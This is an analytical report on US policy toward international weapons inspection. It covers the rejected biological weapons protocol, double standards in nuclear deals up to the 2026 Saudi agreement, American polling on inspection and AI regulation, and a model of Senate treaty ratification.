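The administration went further than the drug makers had asked. PhRMA accepted challenge investigations and declarations, while Mahley rejected the entire text. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that the United States had shocked many delegates by rejecting the very idea of a legally binding protocol. The text also gave the industry much of what it wanted. According to Rosenberg, it exempted most drug factories from declaration, kept confidential information out of the declarations and allowed no sampling during ordinary visits.

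The timing also suggests that industry pressure did not cause the refusal. PhRMA's position changed little between 1996 and 2000, but the government went from supporting a protocol to refusing one within a year. Rosenberg wrote that the drug and biotechnology associations were "lying low" in mid-2001 rather than taking a position on the text. She thought officials had encouraged industry's complaints and used them as a "shield" for concerns they preferred not to discuss. She added that European drug companies, often parts of the same multinationals, had cooperated with governments that favored the protocol. If she is right, a company's attitude to inspectors depended partly on what its government wanted.

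The Pentagon had more at stake than PhRMA in the parts of the text on biodefense, as that September's disclosures about secret germ research showed. It had also resisted random visits since the mid-1990s. Yet Koch's testimony shows that, under Clinton, the Pentagon could accept the idea of a protocol. She may have found it easy to praise an agreement that still seemed far off. Once Tóth presented his text, the agencies had to make a decision they had been able to postpone.

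The new administration's doubts about biological inspection seem to have mattered most. They applied to any version of the protocol, which explains why the administration did not ask for more exemptions. If an inspection has no benefit, even a small risk to a laboratory or a drug company is a reason to refuse it. Rosenberg believed officials used those doubts to hide an ideological hostility to arms treaties. That may be true of some of them, but the technical problem was real, and Mahley had complained about the draft for years under Clinton.

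The drug industry still affected the outcome. In the 1990s, its objections to random visits strengthened the agencies that wanted weaker inspections, and the resulting weaker text was easier to dismiss. The industry also did not support the biological protocol as chemical makers had supported their convention, so Bush could refuse it without upsetting the companies it covered. Major exporters would have complained if a president had rejected the chemical convention.

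Some people in the industry thought inspections could work. In 2004, more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from American drug and biotechnology companies helped a Washington think tank plan trial inspections (CSIS 2004). They built on the work of earlier industry experts who disputed the prevailing view that monitoring the ban effectively would compromise trade or defense secrets.

### Trump's proposal of 2025

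The American position appeared to change on September 23, 2025, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons. He said it would do this "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Fluegel, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, 2025). He also said he would meet with other leaders about the project (NewsNation, *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules*, 2025).

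Specialists disagreed about how seriously to take this. Fluegel, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, urged the convention's members to stop analyzing the details and use the political opening. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an article on The Trench, a website about chemical and biological disarmament, noted that Washington had opposed verification for more than two decades and that Trump had spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance.

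*With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that the convention still had no independent inspection body more than a year after the speech. The earlier negotiations took more than six years, so the delay alone does not show that the proposal has failed. The shortage of people to work on it is a better reason for doubt. According to a Ukrainian news agency's summary of Washington Post reporting, *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (UNN, 2026), the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Joe Biden's presidency and now relies on a small group that includes a part-time employee and a junior fellow without access to classified information.

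Trump's sentence did not mention inspectors, and an AI system that analyzed scientific papers and trade records might not need many, so drug makers would have little reason to fear it. But a government hiding a weapons program would try to keep it out of those records, so inspectors might still have to visit a suspicious plant. AI might help them choose better sites than a lottery would, which would answer part of Mahley's complaint, but companies would still worry about what the inspectors would see.

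### When companies accept inspectors

These two cases suggest that companies support inspection when they expect to lose more by staying outside a treaty than by letting inspectors in. Chemical makers stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, and they had reduced the risk of admitting inspectors by helping to write the rules and testing them. Drug makers thought a single visit could expose an extremely valuable secret, and they would not have lost access to any market if the United States refused the protocol.

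The protocol could have given American drug and equipment makers some of the same incentive that the chemical convention gave chemical exporters. Several developing countries wanted it to replace the Australia Group with trade restrictions aimed only at countries outside the agreement. Western governments resisted because they wanted to keep controlling exports to convention members they distrusted, such as Iran. Their reason was sensible, but their resistance kept out a commercial penalty that might have persuaded the industry to support the protocol.

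The claim also fits the small-business lobby's position in 1997. Senators said in debate that the National Federation of Independent Business opposed the chemical convention, but a vice president of the federation called this "100% incorrect" and said he now believed the treaty would not affect its members.

Two industries are a small sample, and they differed in other ways, including how the government had treated them. The claim is also about companies, which a president can overrule. In 2001 the administration refused even the challenge inspections that drug makers had said they could accept.

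## Great-power position and the double standard

When a president decides whether to admit inspectors, he also weighs what the country would learn from inspecting others. A powerful country usually learns less this way than a weak one, because it has its own satellites and spies and can pay or threaten other governments to open their sites. It also tends to have more secret sites to protect. According to the last of the five explanations, the United States therefore wants other countries to follow rules that don't bind it, and is strong enough to get this.

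### Two theories built on human rights treaties

Scholars developed the best-known versions of this argument to explain why the United States promotes human rights abroad but avoids human rights treaties at home. In *American Exceptionalism and Human Rights*, the Canadian historian Michael Ignatieff divides this behavior into three forms. The first is exemptionalism, in which the United States supports an agreement as long as Americans are exempt from parts of it. The second is a double standard, under which it judges itself and its friends more leniently than its enemies. The third is legal isolationism, his term for American judges' refusal to learn from foreign courts when they interpret American rights.

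Exemptionalism describes the American record on inspection well. The president can refuse an OPCW inspection on national security grounds, and Washington chooses which American facilities the IAEA may visit. Legal isolationism has little bearing on this record, because a judge who issues a warrant for an inspector applies an American statute without relying on foreign rulings. Whether the United States holds a double standard depends on what it has asked of other countries.

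Ignatieff does not think exemptions are unique to the United States. Saudi Arabia, for example, insists that treaty language on free choice of marriage has no effect in its own law. He doubts that universal human rights treaties would exist if countries could not make such exceptions. He does find it unusual that a democracy should practice all three forms so extensively while claiming to lead the world on human rights.

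In *Why Is U.S. Human Rights Policy So Unilateralist?*, the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik attributes U.S. unilateralism on human rights to four traits: the country is powerful, its democracy is stable, its politics are conservative, and its institutions give small groups a veto. Other countries have some of these traits, but he thinks only the United States has all four.

He argued that governments compare what they can get through common rules with what they can get alone, and that strong countries can get more alone. He expected this to matter especially for human rights because courts enforce those treaties, and a powerful country can't bargain with a judge. Inspection agencies answer to councils of governments, where the United States bargains very well, as the removal of the OPCW's director-general showed. That should make inspectors somewhat easier for Washington to accept than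 human rights courts.

But Moravcsik also thought power was an incomplete explanation, because presidents, who presumably care most about American power, rarely opposed human rights treaties. The resistance came from the Senate. Presidents themselves, however, have often resisted inspection. Reagan and George H. W. Bush both narrowed their own proposals, and George W. Bush rejected the biological protocol before the Senate could vote on it. So power may explain more about inspection than about human rights.

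The stable-democracy explanation is harder to apply to inspection. Moravcsik argues that new democracies accept outside courts to protect themselves against a return to dictatorship, while established ones see only the inconvenience. When European governments created their human rights convention after the Second World War, Britain, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian democracies opposed mandatory enforcement. Weapons inspectors do not protect elections, so the argument mostly does not apply to them. Argentina and Brazil are a partial parallel, because they set up joint nuclear inspections in 1991, soon after their armies had given up power. The inspections probably helped civilian presidents control programs that generals had run, a kind of help no American president has needed.

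The argument from conservatism also applies poorly to inspection. Many conservatives opposed human rights treaties because they feared that federal judges would use them against racial segregation or to create welfare rights. Inspecting a missile plant raises neither issue. Moravcsik claimed that the Senate had never approved a binding human rights treaty when Democrats held fewer than 55 seats. He seems to be wrong about the Genocide Convention, which the Senate approved in February 1986, when Republicans had a 53–47 majority, but his rule holds for the other six treaties on his list. It does not hold for inspection, since Democrats had only 45 seats when the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention and were again in the minority when it approved the Additional Protocol in 2004.

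The fourth cause, divided institutions, applies to inspection treaties much as it does to human rights treaties, because both need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### Power and the belief in American virtue

Critics of American double standards often merge two explanations that Ignatieff separates. The first is that the United States exempts itself because it is powerful, as any country with the same advantages would. The second is that Americans exempt themselves because they think their country is morally better than others. Ignatieff describes a "messianic" tradition in which America teaches the world about liberty and has nothing to learn in return. He also admits that neither explanation is precise enough to show why American policy changes.

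The two claims lead to different predictions about presidents. *Whither the "City Upon a Hill"?*, an article on Donald Trump's foreign policy, defines American exceptionalism as the belief that the United States is superior, has a mission in the world, and will escape the decline of earlier great powers. It reports that Barack Obama invoked the idea in 31 percent more speeches than the average for other presidents since 1945, while Trump, in his first year, invoked it at less than half the postwar average. The article argues that Trump rejects the belief and sees the United States as a country like any other, competing for wealth and military strength.

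If belief in American virtue caused the exemptions, Obama should have insisted on them more than Trump, because he expressed that belief in more speeches. Yet Obama agreed to let Russian officers count warheads on American missiles, and Trump has kept the existing exemptions while making a new one for Saudi Arabia. Counting speeches is a crude way to measure what a president believes, and senators and officials may hold the belief even when the president doesn't. Still, the double standard seems able to continue without that belief.

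The belief may do more to explain why the United States keeps proposing international systems. Ruggie's *American Exceptionalism, Exemptionalism, and Global Governance* argues that the country did more than any other to create the postwar institutions, and that two conflicting kinds of exceptionalism affected its work from the start. Franklin Roosevelt had to overcome the isolationism of the 1930s, and appealing to a sense of mission could do that better than talking about the balance of power. This would fit Ignatieff's main objection to the power explanation, that a country interested only in its own freedom would not have built a system that constrains it.

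### When the United States does the asking

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Harry Truman, presented the first American proposal for nuclear inspection, which would have placed heavy demands on every country. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities in the world and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, which then had the only atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

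The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. In December a United Nations commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet agreement.

The Baruch Plan does not fit the power explanation well. While the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it offered to let an international body eventually manage its nuclear plants, which is far more than any later treaty has required. The order of events did favor Washington, since other countries would have opened their territory while it still had the only bombs. Supporters of the power explanation can reply that American officials knew the monopoly was temporary and were trying to get something for it before it ended. Some of these officials also expected Moscow to refuse, and a government risks little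 by offering terms it expects the other side to reject.

Dwight Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955 fits the explanation better. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The terms were equal, but the United States already published much of what a Soviet pilot would have photographed, while the Soviet Union was mostly closed. Nikita Khrushchev called the proposal a way to spy. A year later American U-2 planes began photographing Soviet territory without permission.

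A later Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, allowed Russian planes to fly over the United States. Trump withdrew from it in 2020, citing Russian violations. Several European allies agreed about the violations but wanted to keep the treaty. They had fewer satellites than the United States, so the flights were more useful to them, which is what the power explanation predicts.

The United States has sometimes had to make concessions to weaker countries to get the rules it wanted. During the negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany and Japan complained that IAEA inspectors would burden their nuclear industries and leave American competitors alone. In December 1967 Lyndon Johnson offered to accept the same inspections at American nuclear facilities, except those with direct national security significance. This became the "voluntary offer" under which the IAEA now works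 in the United States.

The United States has asked its enemies to accept much more inspection than it accepts itself. In November 2002 it persuaded the UN Security Council to demand that Iraq give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any site. Sixteen months earlier it had told negotiators in Geneva that even the most intrusive inspections would reveal little about biological weapons. The two positions look inconsistent, although some senior officials, including Vice President Dick Cheney, also said publicly that inspections in Iraq would provide no assurance. In May 2018, after leaving the nuclear deal with Iran, the Trump administration demanded that Iran give the IAEA "unqualified access to all sites throughout the entire country", though no American president has offered the IAEA comparable access to American sites.

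These demands alone do not prove a double standard. Iraq had used chemical weapons and lost a war, and Iran had hidden nuclear work from the IAEA for years. A government can reasonably want more inspection of a country that has cheated. Looking at how Washington treats a friendly country that also presents a risk would help show whether it favors its friends.

### The Saudi nuclear agreement

Saudi Arabia is such a friend. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement that would let American companies supply the kingdom with civilian nuclear technology for 30 years. The deal could allow the kingdom to enrich uranium, possibly up to 20 percent, after joint studies and with American consent. The machines that enrich uranium for reactor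 fuel can also make material for a bomb.

Earlier talks had stalled for more than a decade, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), because the Saudis would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment. The United States had helped create the protocol and spent years urging every country to adopt it. As secretary of state, Marco Rubio has defended an agreement that requires neither concession, although as a senator he wrote a bill with the Democrat Ed Markey that would have required both from Riyadh.

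Instead of the protocol, Saudi Arabia accepted a special arrangement with the United States that the IAEA will carry out. Inspectors can visit "covered sites", where the two countries work together, with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there. They can take environmental samples and ask for a ten-year plan of Saudi nuclear activities. These rights go beyond the ordinary safeguards Saudi Arabia already accepts at its declared sites. But the arrangement apparently gives inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites, where a secret program would be. If a visit leaves a question open, the two governments promise only to consult the agency about how to resolve it.

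The Arms Control Association opposes the agreement, so it has a reason to stress this gap. But the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a Washington think tank far more hawkish on Iran, reads the terms the same way, as did Reuters, which saw the text. Just Security notes that every other country to reach such an agreement with the United States since 2020 had signed the Additional Protocol. A December 2019 defense law requires the president to send Congress a justification for any exception, and Saudi Arabia is the first exception.

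The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, called the inspection terms "very satisfactory", and the agency's board approved them. His opinion deserves some weight because his inspectors will do the work. But The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief* points out that he was running for UN secretary-general and needed the United States not to block him. Grossi also said the Additional Protocol would give his agency more access.

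The administration argues that American involvement will make the Saudi program more transparent and keep Russia and China from building it. This would be a good argument if the alternative were a Chinese enrichment plant with no extra inspections, but the Arms Control Association doubts that it is. Neither Russia nor China has supplied the kingdom with enrichment technology, and both belong to a group of nuclear suppliers whose guidelines discourage such sales without the protocol. But the guidelines are not binding, and the United States has just weakened them.

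Senators have argued openly about the double standard. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026 partly to destroy its nuclear program, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said it made no sense to stop one Middle Eastern country from getting a weapon while encouraging another. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called the comparison between Iran and Saudi Arabia "a false equivalency" because Iran was determined to build a bomb. He added that the IAEA would notice if the Saudis departed from their agreement. That claim is the weakest part of his case, because the inspectors would have no right to look outside the agreed sites.

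In early December 2026 the Senate was preparing to vote on a resolution to block Trump's civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026), the deal could take effect after December 14 unless both houses voted against it, and Trump could veto their resolution. He has also said he will not complete the agreement unless Saudi Arabia recognizes Israel, though the text does not include that condition.

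### Power, friendship or risk

Washington has set very different terms for countries that wanted its nuclear technology or relief from its sanctions.

| Country | Relations with Washington | Weapons risk | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (2006–08) | Improving | Already had nuclear weapons | Inspection of reactors that India listed as civilian; later a weak version of the Additional Protocol |
| United Arab Emirates (2009) | Friendly | Low | Additional Protocol; no enrichment |
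| Iran (2015) | Hostile | High, with a past weapons program | Additional Protocol; continuous monitoring of enrichment; a deadline for access to other sites |
| Saudi Arabia (2026) | Friendly | Has threatened to match an Iranian bomb | Short-notice visits to covered sites; enrichment possible |

The Emirates got much stricter terms than Saudi Arabia, which had more to bargain with. The Saudis were offering reactor contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, they had invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid, and Trump wanted them to recognize Israel. India was also in a strong position, because it already had the bomb and George W. Bush wanted its help to balance China. Friendship can't explain the Emirates' stricter terms, and neither can risk, because the Emirates had made no threat to build a bomb.

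The United States can change how it treats a friendly country, as it did with Israel. In the early 1960s John F. Kennedy pressed the Israeli government hard to let American scientists visit its reactor at Dimona, and they went several times. The visits ended in 1969, when Israel had probably already built its first nuclear weapons. The United States has not made inspection of Dimona a condition of its support since then. The two countries were at least as close as before, but inspectors could no longer prevent an Israeli bomb.

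The standard therefore seems to depend on what Washington wants from a country and how easily that country can refuse. Risk matters too, since Iran faced the toughest demands. But a risky country can get easier terms than a safer one if it has more to offer.

### How China, Russia and India behave

If American power explains American exemptions, other large countries should want exemptions too. They mostly do, though they ask for them in different ways.

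China, Russia and India all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and admit OPCW inspectors. During the negotiations, China wanted weaker challenge inspections than the United States did. It had only limited success, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's governing council votes within 12 hours to stop it. India denied having chemical weapons before it joined, then declared a stockpile. Both India and Russia destroyed their declared weapons under inspection. After a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Britain accused Russia of keeping a secret program. That June, the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The United States voted in favor, and Russia, China and India voted against.

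Russia has protected its biological sites from inspection at least as carefully as the United States has. In the early 1990s it promised to let American and British officials visit them, but it never opened its military laboratories and the arrangement collapsed. In the protocol talks, China and several developing countries wanted tight limits on visits and investigations. Since the American refusal in 2001, China, Russia and India have all called for a binding agreement on compliance, but they risked little by doing so as long as Washington was likely to refuse. It is hard to know whether China would admit inspectors to its military laboratories, because the American refusal has meant that it hasn't had to decide.

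China resisted inspection under the test ban treaty more than the United States did. It wanted a high threshold for approving an inspection, and negotiators agreed to require votes from 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council. China and India also objected to letting a country request an inspection based on its own intelligence, which would mainly have helped the United States. The final text allows such evidence if the country obtained it lawfully. China signed the treaty but has not ratified it, and India has refused to sign. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

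Resistance to inspection is therefore common among the largest powers. Moravcsik found the same pattern in human rights enforcement, which the Soviet Union, China and India also avoided. This is further evidence against the claim about American virtue, since these governments did not share the American sense of mission, although the Soviet Union had its own.

Medium-sized powers tend to be more willing to accept inspection. Britain and France, which both have nuclear weapons, ratified the test ban in 1998. Ignatieff suggests that countries such as France, Germany and Canada support international law partly because it restrains the United States. This would explain why France and Canada opposed looser chemical inspections in 1991, but not why Britain, Australia and Japan took the American side.

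The United States still differs from the other large powers in two ways. It proposed many of the inspection systems it later limited, which makes its exemptions look more hypocritical than China's. It also debates its exemptions in public and writes them into law. Chinese officials can keep an inspector out of a building without a public vote, so the American record may look worse partly because more of it is visible.

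### Slow power and changing decisions

The main objection to the power explanation is that American decisions have varied from one treaty to the next, too quickly for slow changes in American power to explain. The United States was the world's only superpower throughout the period from 1997 to 2004, when it accepted chemical inspections, rejected the test ban, refused biological inspections and accepted the Additional Protocol.

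Defenders of the explanation reply that a powerful country can respond differently to each treaty, because each offers it something different. The chemical convention made other countries destroy weapons that the United States was already destroying. The Additional Protocol placed little burden on the United States, which could keep inspectors away from sensitive sites, and joining made it easier to ask others to join. US officials expected to learn almost nothing from biological inspections. On this view, a powerful country judges each treaty separately and is powerful enough to refuse the ones that offer too little.

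This reply works less well for the test ban. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, about half of all tests in history, so a ban would have helped preserve its lead. A country simply protecting its power would probably have ratified the treaty, as Clinton and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted.

The reply is also too flexible, because almost any decision can look like a calculation of advantage afterward. It would be easier to test if it made a definite prediction, such as that the United States will open its most sensitive sites only when a country of similar strength insists on it and Washington cannot get the same information alone. The INF Treaty, START I, New START and the limited access that the United States gives the IAEA all fit that prediction. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits only in part, because it opened thousands of private plants to an international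 agency, though Congress kept a way to shut inspectors out of any site that mattered enough.

The Saudi agreement presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale. For years before 2026, the kingdom had money and rival bidders and stubbornly opposed the Additional Protocol, yet earlier American administrations still insisted on it. Saudi bargaining power helps explain why the talks took so long, but it was Trump who decided to drop the demand.

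## What the American public thinks of inspection and international bodies

In polls about weapons inspection, large majorities of Americans have favored it, including inspection of the United States, though the size of the majority depends a good deal on how the question is worded. These polls give little support to the idea that a president or senator who turns inspectors away is simply doing what voters want.

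### Inspectors in American laboratories

The most useful poll dates from March 2004, less than three years after the George W. Bush administration rejected the biological weapons protocol. The Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA), a research group linked to the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,311 adults between March 16 and 22. In the questionnaire, *Americans on WMD Proliferation* (2004), one group of respondents read that there was some controversy over letting international inspectors examine biological research laboratories "in all countries, including the US". Ninety-two percent of that group said inspectors should have that right, and 7 percent said no.

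A separate group, about two-fifths of the sample, read an argument on each side before answering. The argument against was that inspectors in American laboratories might learn things that would help their own countries in commercial biotechnology and biodefense. The argument in favor was that Iran, North Korea, Russia and China had signed the treaty, so being able to inspect their laboratories would make the United States safer. Of this group, 76 percent favored inspections and 20 percent opposed them.

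The fear of espionage therefore seems to have reduced support for inspection somewhat, but not enough to threaten its majority. The exact effect is uncertain because the second group was also asked a slightly different question, about only "certain" laboratories. Respondents also did not read the argument Ambassador Mahley had stressed in Geneva, that inspections would fail to catch cheats. A real campaign against a treaty would presumably reduce support more than one sentence in a questionnaire did.

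An earlier poll also suggests that the public disagreed with Bush. Democracy Now!'s *The Bush Administration Is Out of Step* (December 2001) reported that most Americans supported mandatory inspections of possible biological weapons facilities.

### How the wording changes the answer

The table compares questions about treaties in general, inspection of other countries, inspection at home and inspection by the United Nations.

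| What the question described | Poll | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| US participation in a treaty banning all biological weapons | PIPA, 2004 | 91% |
| Pressing Pakistan to admit nuclear inspectors, at the risk of losing its help against al Qaeda | PIPA, 2004 | 64% |
| Giving international agencies more power to make intrusive inspections, instead of relying more on threats of force | PIPA, 2004 | 73% |
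| Inspectors in biological laboratories in all countries, including the US | PIPA, 2004 | 92% |
| Similar inspections, after an argument on each side | PIPA, 2004 | 76% |
| A treaty against autonomous weapons, with a UN agency inspecting members' weapons | Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | 74% |

Support was around 90 percent when a question mentioned no drawback, and between 64 and 76 percent when it included a drawback, an alternative or an opposing argument. These figures don't show that Americans prefer inspecting other countries to being inspected themselves, but they don't rule it out either, because the Pakistan question made respondents weigh inspection against the hunt for al Qaeda.

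Support for the nuclear test ban fell less after people read arguments about it. The Chicago Council on Foreign Relations found in June 2002 that 81 percent of Americans wanted the United States to take part in the ban. When PIPA repeated the question in 2004, 87 percent did, and 84 percent still did after reading arguments for and against. Arguments may weaken support for inspection at home more than support for a treaty in general. But the same people answered both test ban questions, and some may have stuck to their first answer to be consistent.

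The Program for Public Consultation, also at the University of Maryland, ran the 2025 survey. It gives people a briefing and arguments before asking for their opinion. Between July 30 and August 7, it questioned 1,202 adults about a treaty on weapons that can decide to fire without a human. Countries that joined would let a UN agency inspect their weapons systems. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports almost equal support among Republicans (75 percent) and Democrats (77 percent), but lower support among independents (63 percent).

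This result is weaker evidence about UN inspectors than it first appears. Neither of the opposing arguments mentioned inspectors, and the final question was only about working toward a treaty, so someone who liked the ban but disliked the inspections could still have said yes. The survey also did not test the same treaty with a different inspector, so it cannot show whether the UN's involvement made people more or less willing to accept the treaty. The Program for Public Consultation noted that support was down from 81 percent in 2024, but the earlier survey covered registered voters and the later one all adults, which may explain part of the drop.

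Many Americans also held conflicting views about UN inspections in Iraq shortly before the 2003 invasion. *Poll Reveals Deep Conflicts on Iraq Policy* (Rosenbaum, 2003) reports a survey by the Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA) in which 77 percent agreed that military action was necessary because Iraq would not cooperate with inspectors, while 71 percent found an argument for continued inspections convincing, so at least 48 percent accepted both arguments. PIPA's director, Steven Kull, said in the program's *Americans on Iraq and the UN Inspections* (2003) that a very large part of the public was having this debate "within their own minds".

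### Polls on AI

In February 2024, Kull's group asked 3,610 registered voters the closest question to foreign inspection of AI companies. Three-quarters wanted the United States to work toward an international organization with "intrusive powers to monitor and regulate large-scale AI projects" that could cause international harm (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). The idea came from calls for an AI counterpart to the IAEA. An agency with intrusive powers might well send inspectors to American companies, but the description doesn't show whether respondents had such visits in mind.

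More recent polls have mostly been about domestic rules and the speed of development. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, 80 percent of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans and independents.

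By autumn 2026 most Americans also wanted AI development to slow down. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported that in a Quinnipiac University poll from about the same time, 47 percent wanted to slow the development of powerful AI so that its safety could be assessed, and another 30 percent wanted to pause it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

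Competition with China is the obvious argument against a slowdown, but its appeal to the public is harder to measure. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to do so. The gap may be mostly due to differences in which answers each pollster counted.

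Other wording effects are easier to see. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissions polls, asked 1,007 likely voters about a data center in their community. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57 percent wanted to keep it out if there were no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent did if it came with safety rules. In the same poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans supported a formal review of AI models, the Miami Herald reported. But Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that the institute found 72 percent support in both parties for mandatory safety tests before release. The 12-point party gap on "review" disappeared when the question was about "tests," though respondents may have pictured much the same thing.

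The party gap may also depend on who is president. In the 2024 Maryland survey, when Joe Biden was in office, 81 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of Republicans wanted AI companies to tell the government on request how they had trained their systems. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) put the figures at 76 percent and 77 percent in 2025, under Trump. Support for government audits changed in a similar way, from 82 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans to 78 percent and 82 percent. The comparison is rough because the two surveys sampled different populations. Still, people may be more willing to let the government see a company's records when their own party is in power, which makes it hard to guess how they would feel about an international agency that neither party runs.

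In June and July 2026, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). The Republican figure had been 53 percent a few months earlier.

None of these results measures what Americans think of foreign inspectors at American AI companies. Someone who wants stricter safety rules might still want only American officials to enforce them.

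### Why senators can ignore the majority

Voters can't punish a senator for rejecting a treaty if they don't know the Senate rejected it. In March 2004, more than four years after the Senate defeated the nuclear test ban treaty, 56 percent of Americans thought the United States took part in it. Most also misunderstood Bush's position on biological inspections. *Americans on WMD Proliferation* (Kull, Ramsay and colleagues, 2004) found that 74 percent believed the United States favored inspecting laboratories in all countries, including its own, and only 23 percent knew it opposed this.

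The same survey found that 85 percent wanted American and Russian nuclear reductions to be part of a legally binding and verifiable agreement. Bush had signed the Moscow Treaty two years earlier without any verification provisions, and he won reelection that November. This suggests that a president can depart far from majority opinion on inspection with little political damage, although voters had many other concerns in 2004 and his victory does not show that they approved of his arms control policy.

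Opponents of a treaty may care about it much more than its supporters do. In a 2016 piece for the Stimson Center, Krepon wrote that the public did not want renewed nuclear testing, but that Republicans who supported diplomacy to reduce nuclear dangers could expect fierce opposition from their own party. He noted that no Republican in Congress had supported the nuclear deal with Iran. If he is right, a Republican senator who votes for an inspection treaty will do what many people want, but they will probably not notice, and the vote will anger a smaller number who may vote against him in the next primary.

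This explanation fits the test ban and the biological protocol, but it is only partly proven. Most of these polls measure how many people favor inspection, not how strongly they feel. Krepon supported arms control and was angry at the Republicans he was describing. The chemical convention is a partial exception, because some Republicans feared what voters would think of a party linked to poison gas, and a dispute over managed access would have been much harder to explain in a campaign advertisement.

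AI has become more important to voters, which could make a senator's position riskier. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which Blue Rose Research prepared for an advocacy coalition, ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in March 2026 but found it rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. After the midterm elections, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers group 80,000 Hours, estimated that AI had been perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the vote against Republicans. This was his own judgment, not a poll result, and he wants Congress to slow AI development. His claim that four in five Americans would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly matches Gallup's figure. He also said that 67 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, which is close to the AP-NORC result but seems to come from another poll.

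Much of the recent change in opinion concerns local construction. Between early spring and summer 2026, the share of Americans opposed to a data center in their area rose 12 points to 61 percent, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), while broader views of AI stayed about the same. A senator could respond to these voters by opposing a building permit without taking a position on who should inspect the data center.

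### The price of a senator's support

Since few voters follow the details, a president who wants a treaty mostly has to persuade senators. Political scientists have long argued that hawks find this easier than doves, citing Richard Nixon's opening to China. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) explain this advantage with a mathematical model and compare the model with the politics of four nuclear agreements. They leave voters out of the model, noting that just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, 83 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about it.

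In the model, each politician weighs the cost of weapons against the international influence they bring. If the country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share *f*, a politician values the result at

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*).

The first part is what remains for use at home. The second is the country's share of some international prize, such as influence over a region, multiplied by *g*, which is higher for hawks.

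The president knows whether the rival will comply with a treaty, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. A strongly dovish president would want to cut weapons even if the rival cheated, so the senator learns little from his support about whether the treaty is safe. A hawkish president would want those cuts only if the rival was going to comply, so his support is more convincing.

A dovish president can get around this by winning over a hawkish senator who specializes in defense and knows as much about the rival as the president does. The president may have to offer a concession in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. If the specialist is hawkish enough, other senators can trust his endorsement even when they know about the concession, presumably because he would still refuse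 a treaty he thought dangerous.

The four cases fit this account reasonably well. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble getting approval for the first strategic arms limitation agreements and the Moscow Treaty. Jimmy Carter came close to trading higher defense spending for approval of a second strategic arms limitation treaty, but a series of crises made senators trust the Soviet Union less. Barack Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernization of the American nuclear arsenal.

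However, four cases are too few to separate the effect of the president's reputation from the effect of the treaties' contents. The Moscow Treaty demanded little, so a dovish president might also have gotten it through easily. In the model, a hawkish senator and a partisan one may behave the same way, which is one reason the motives behind the test ban vote are hard to tell apart.

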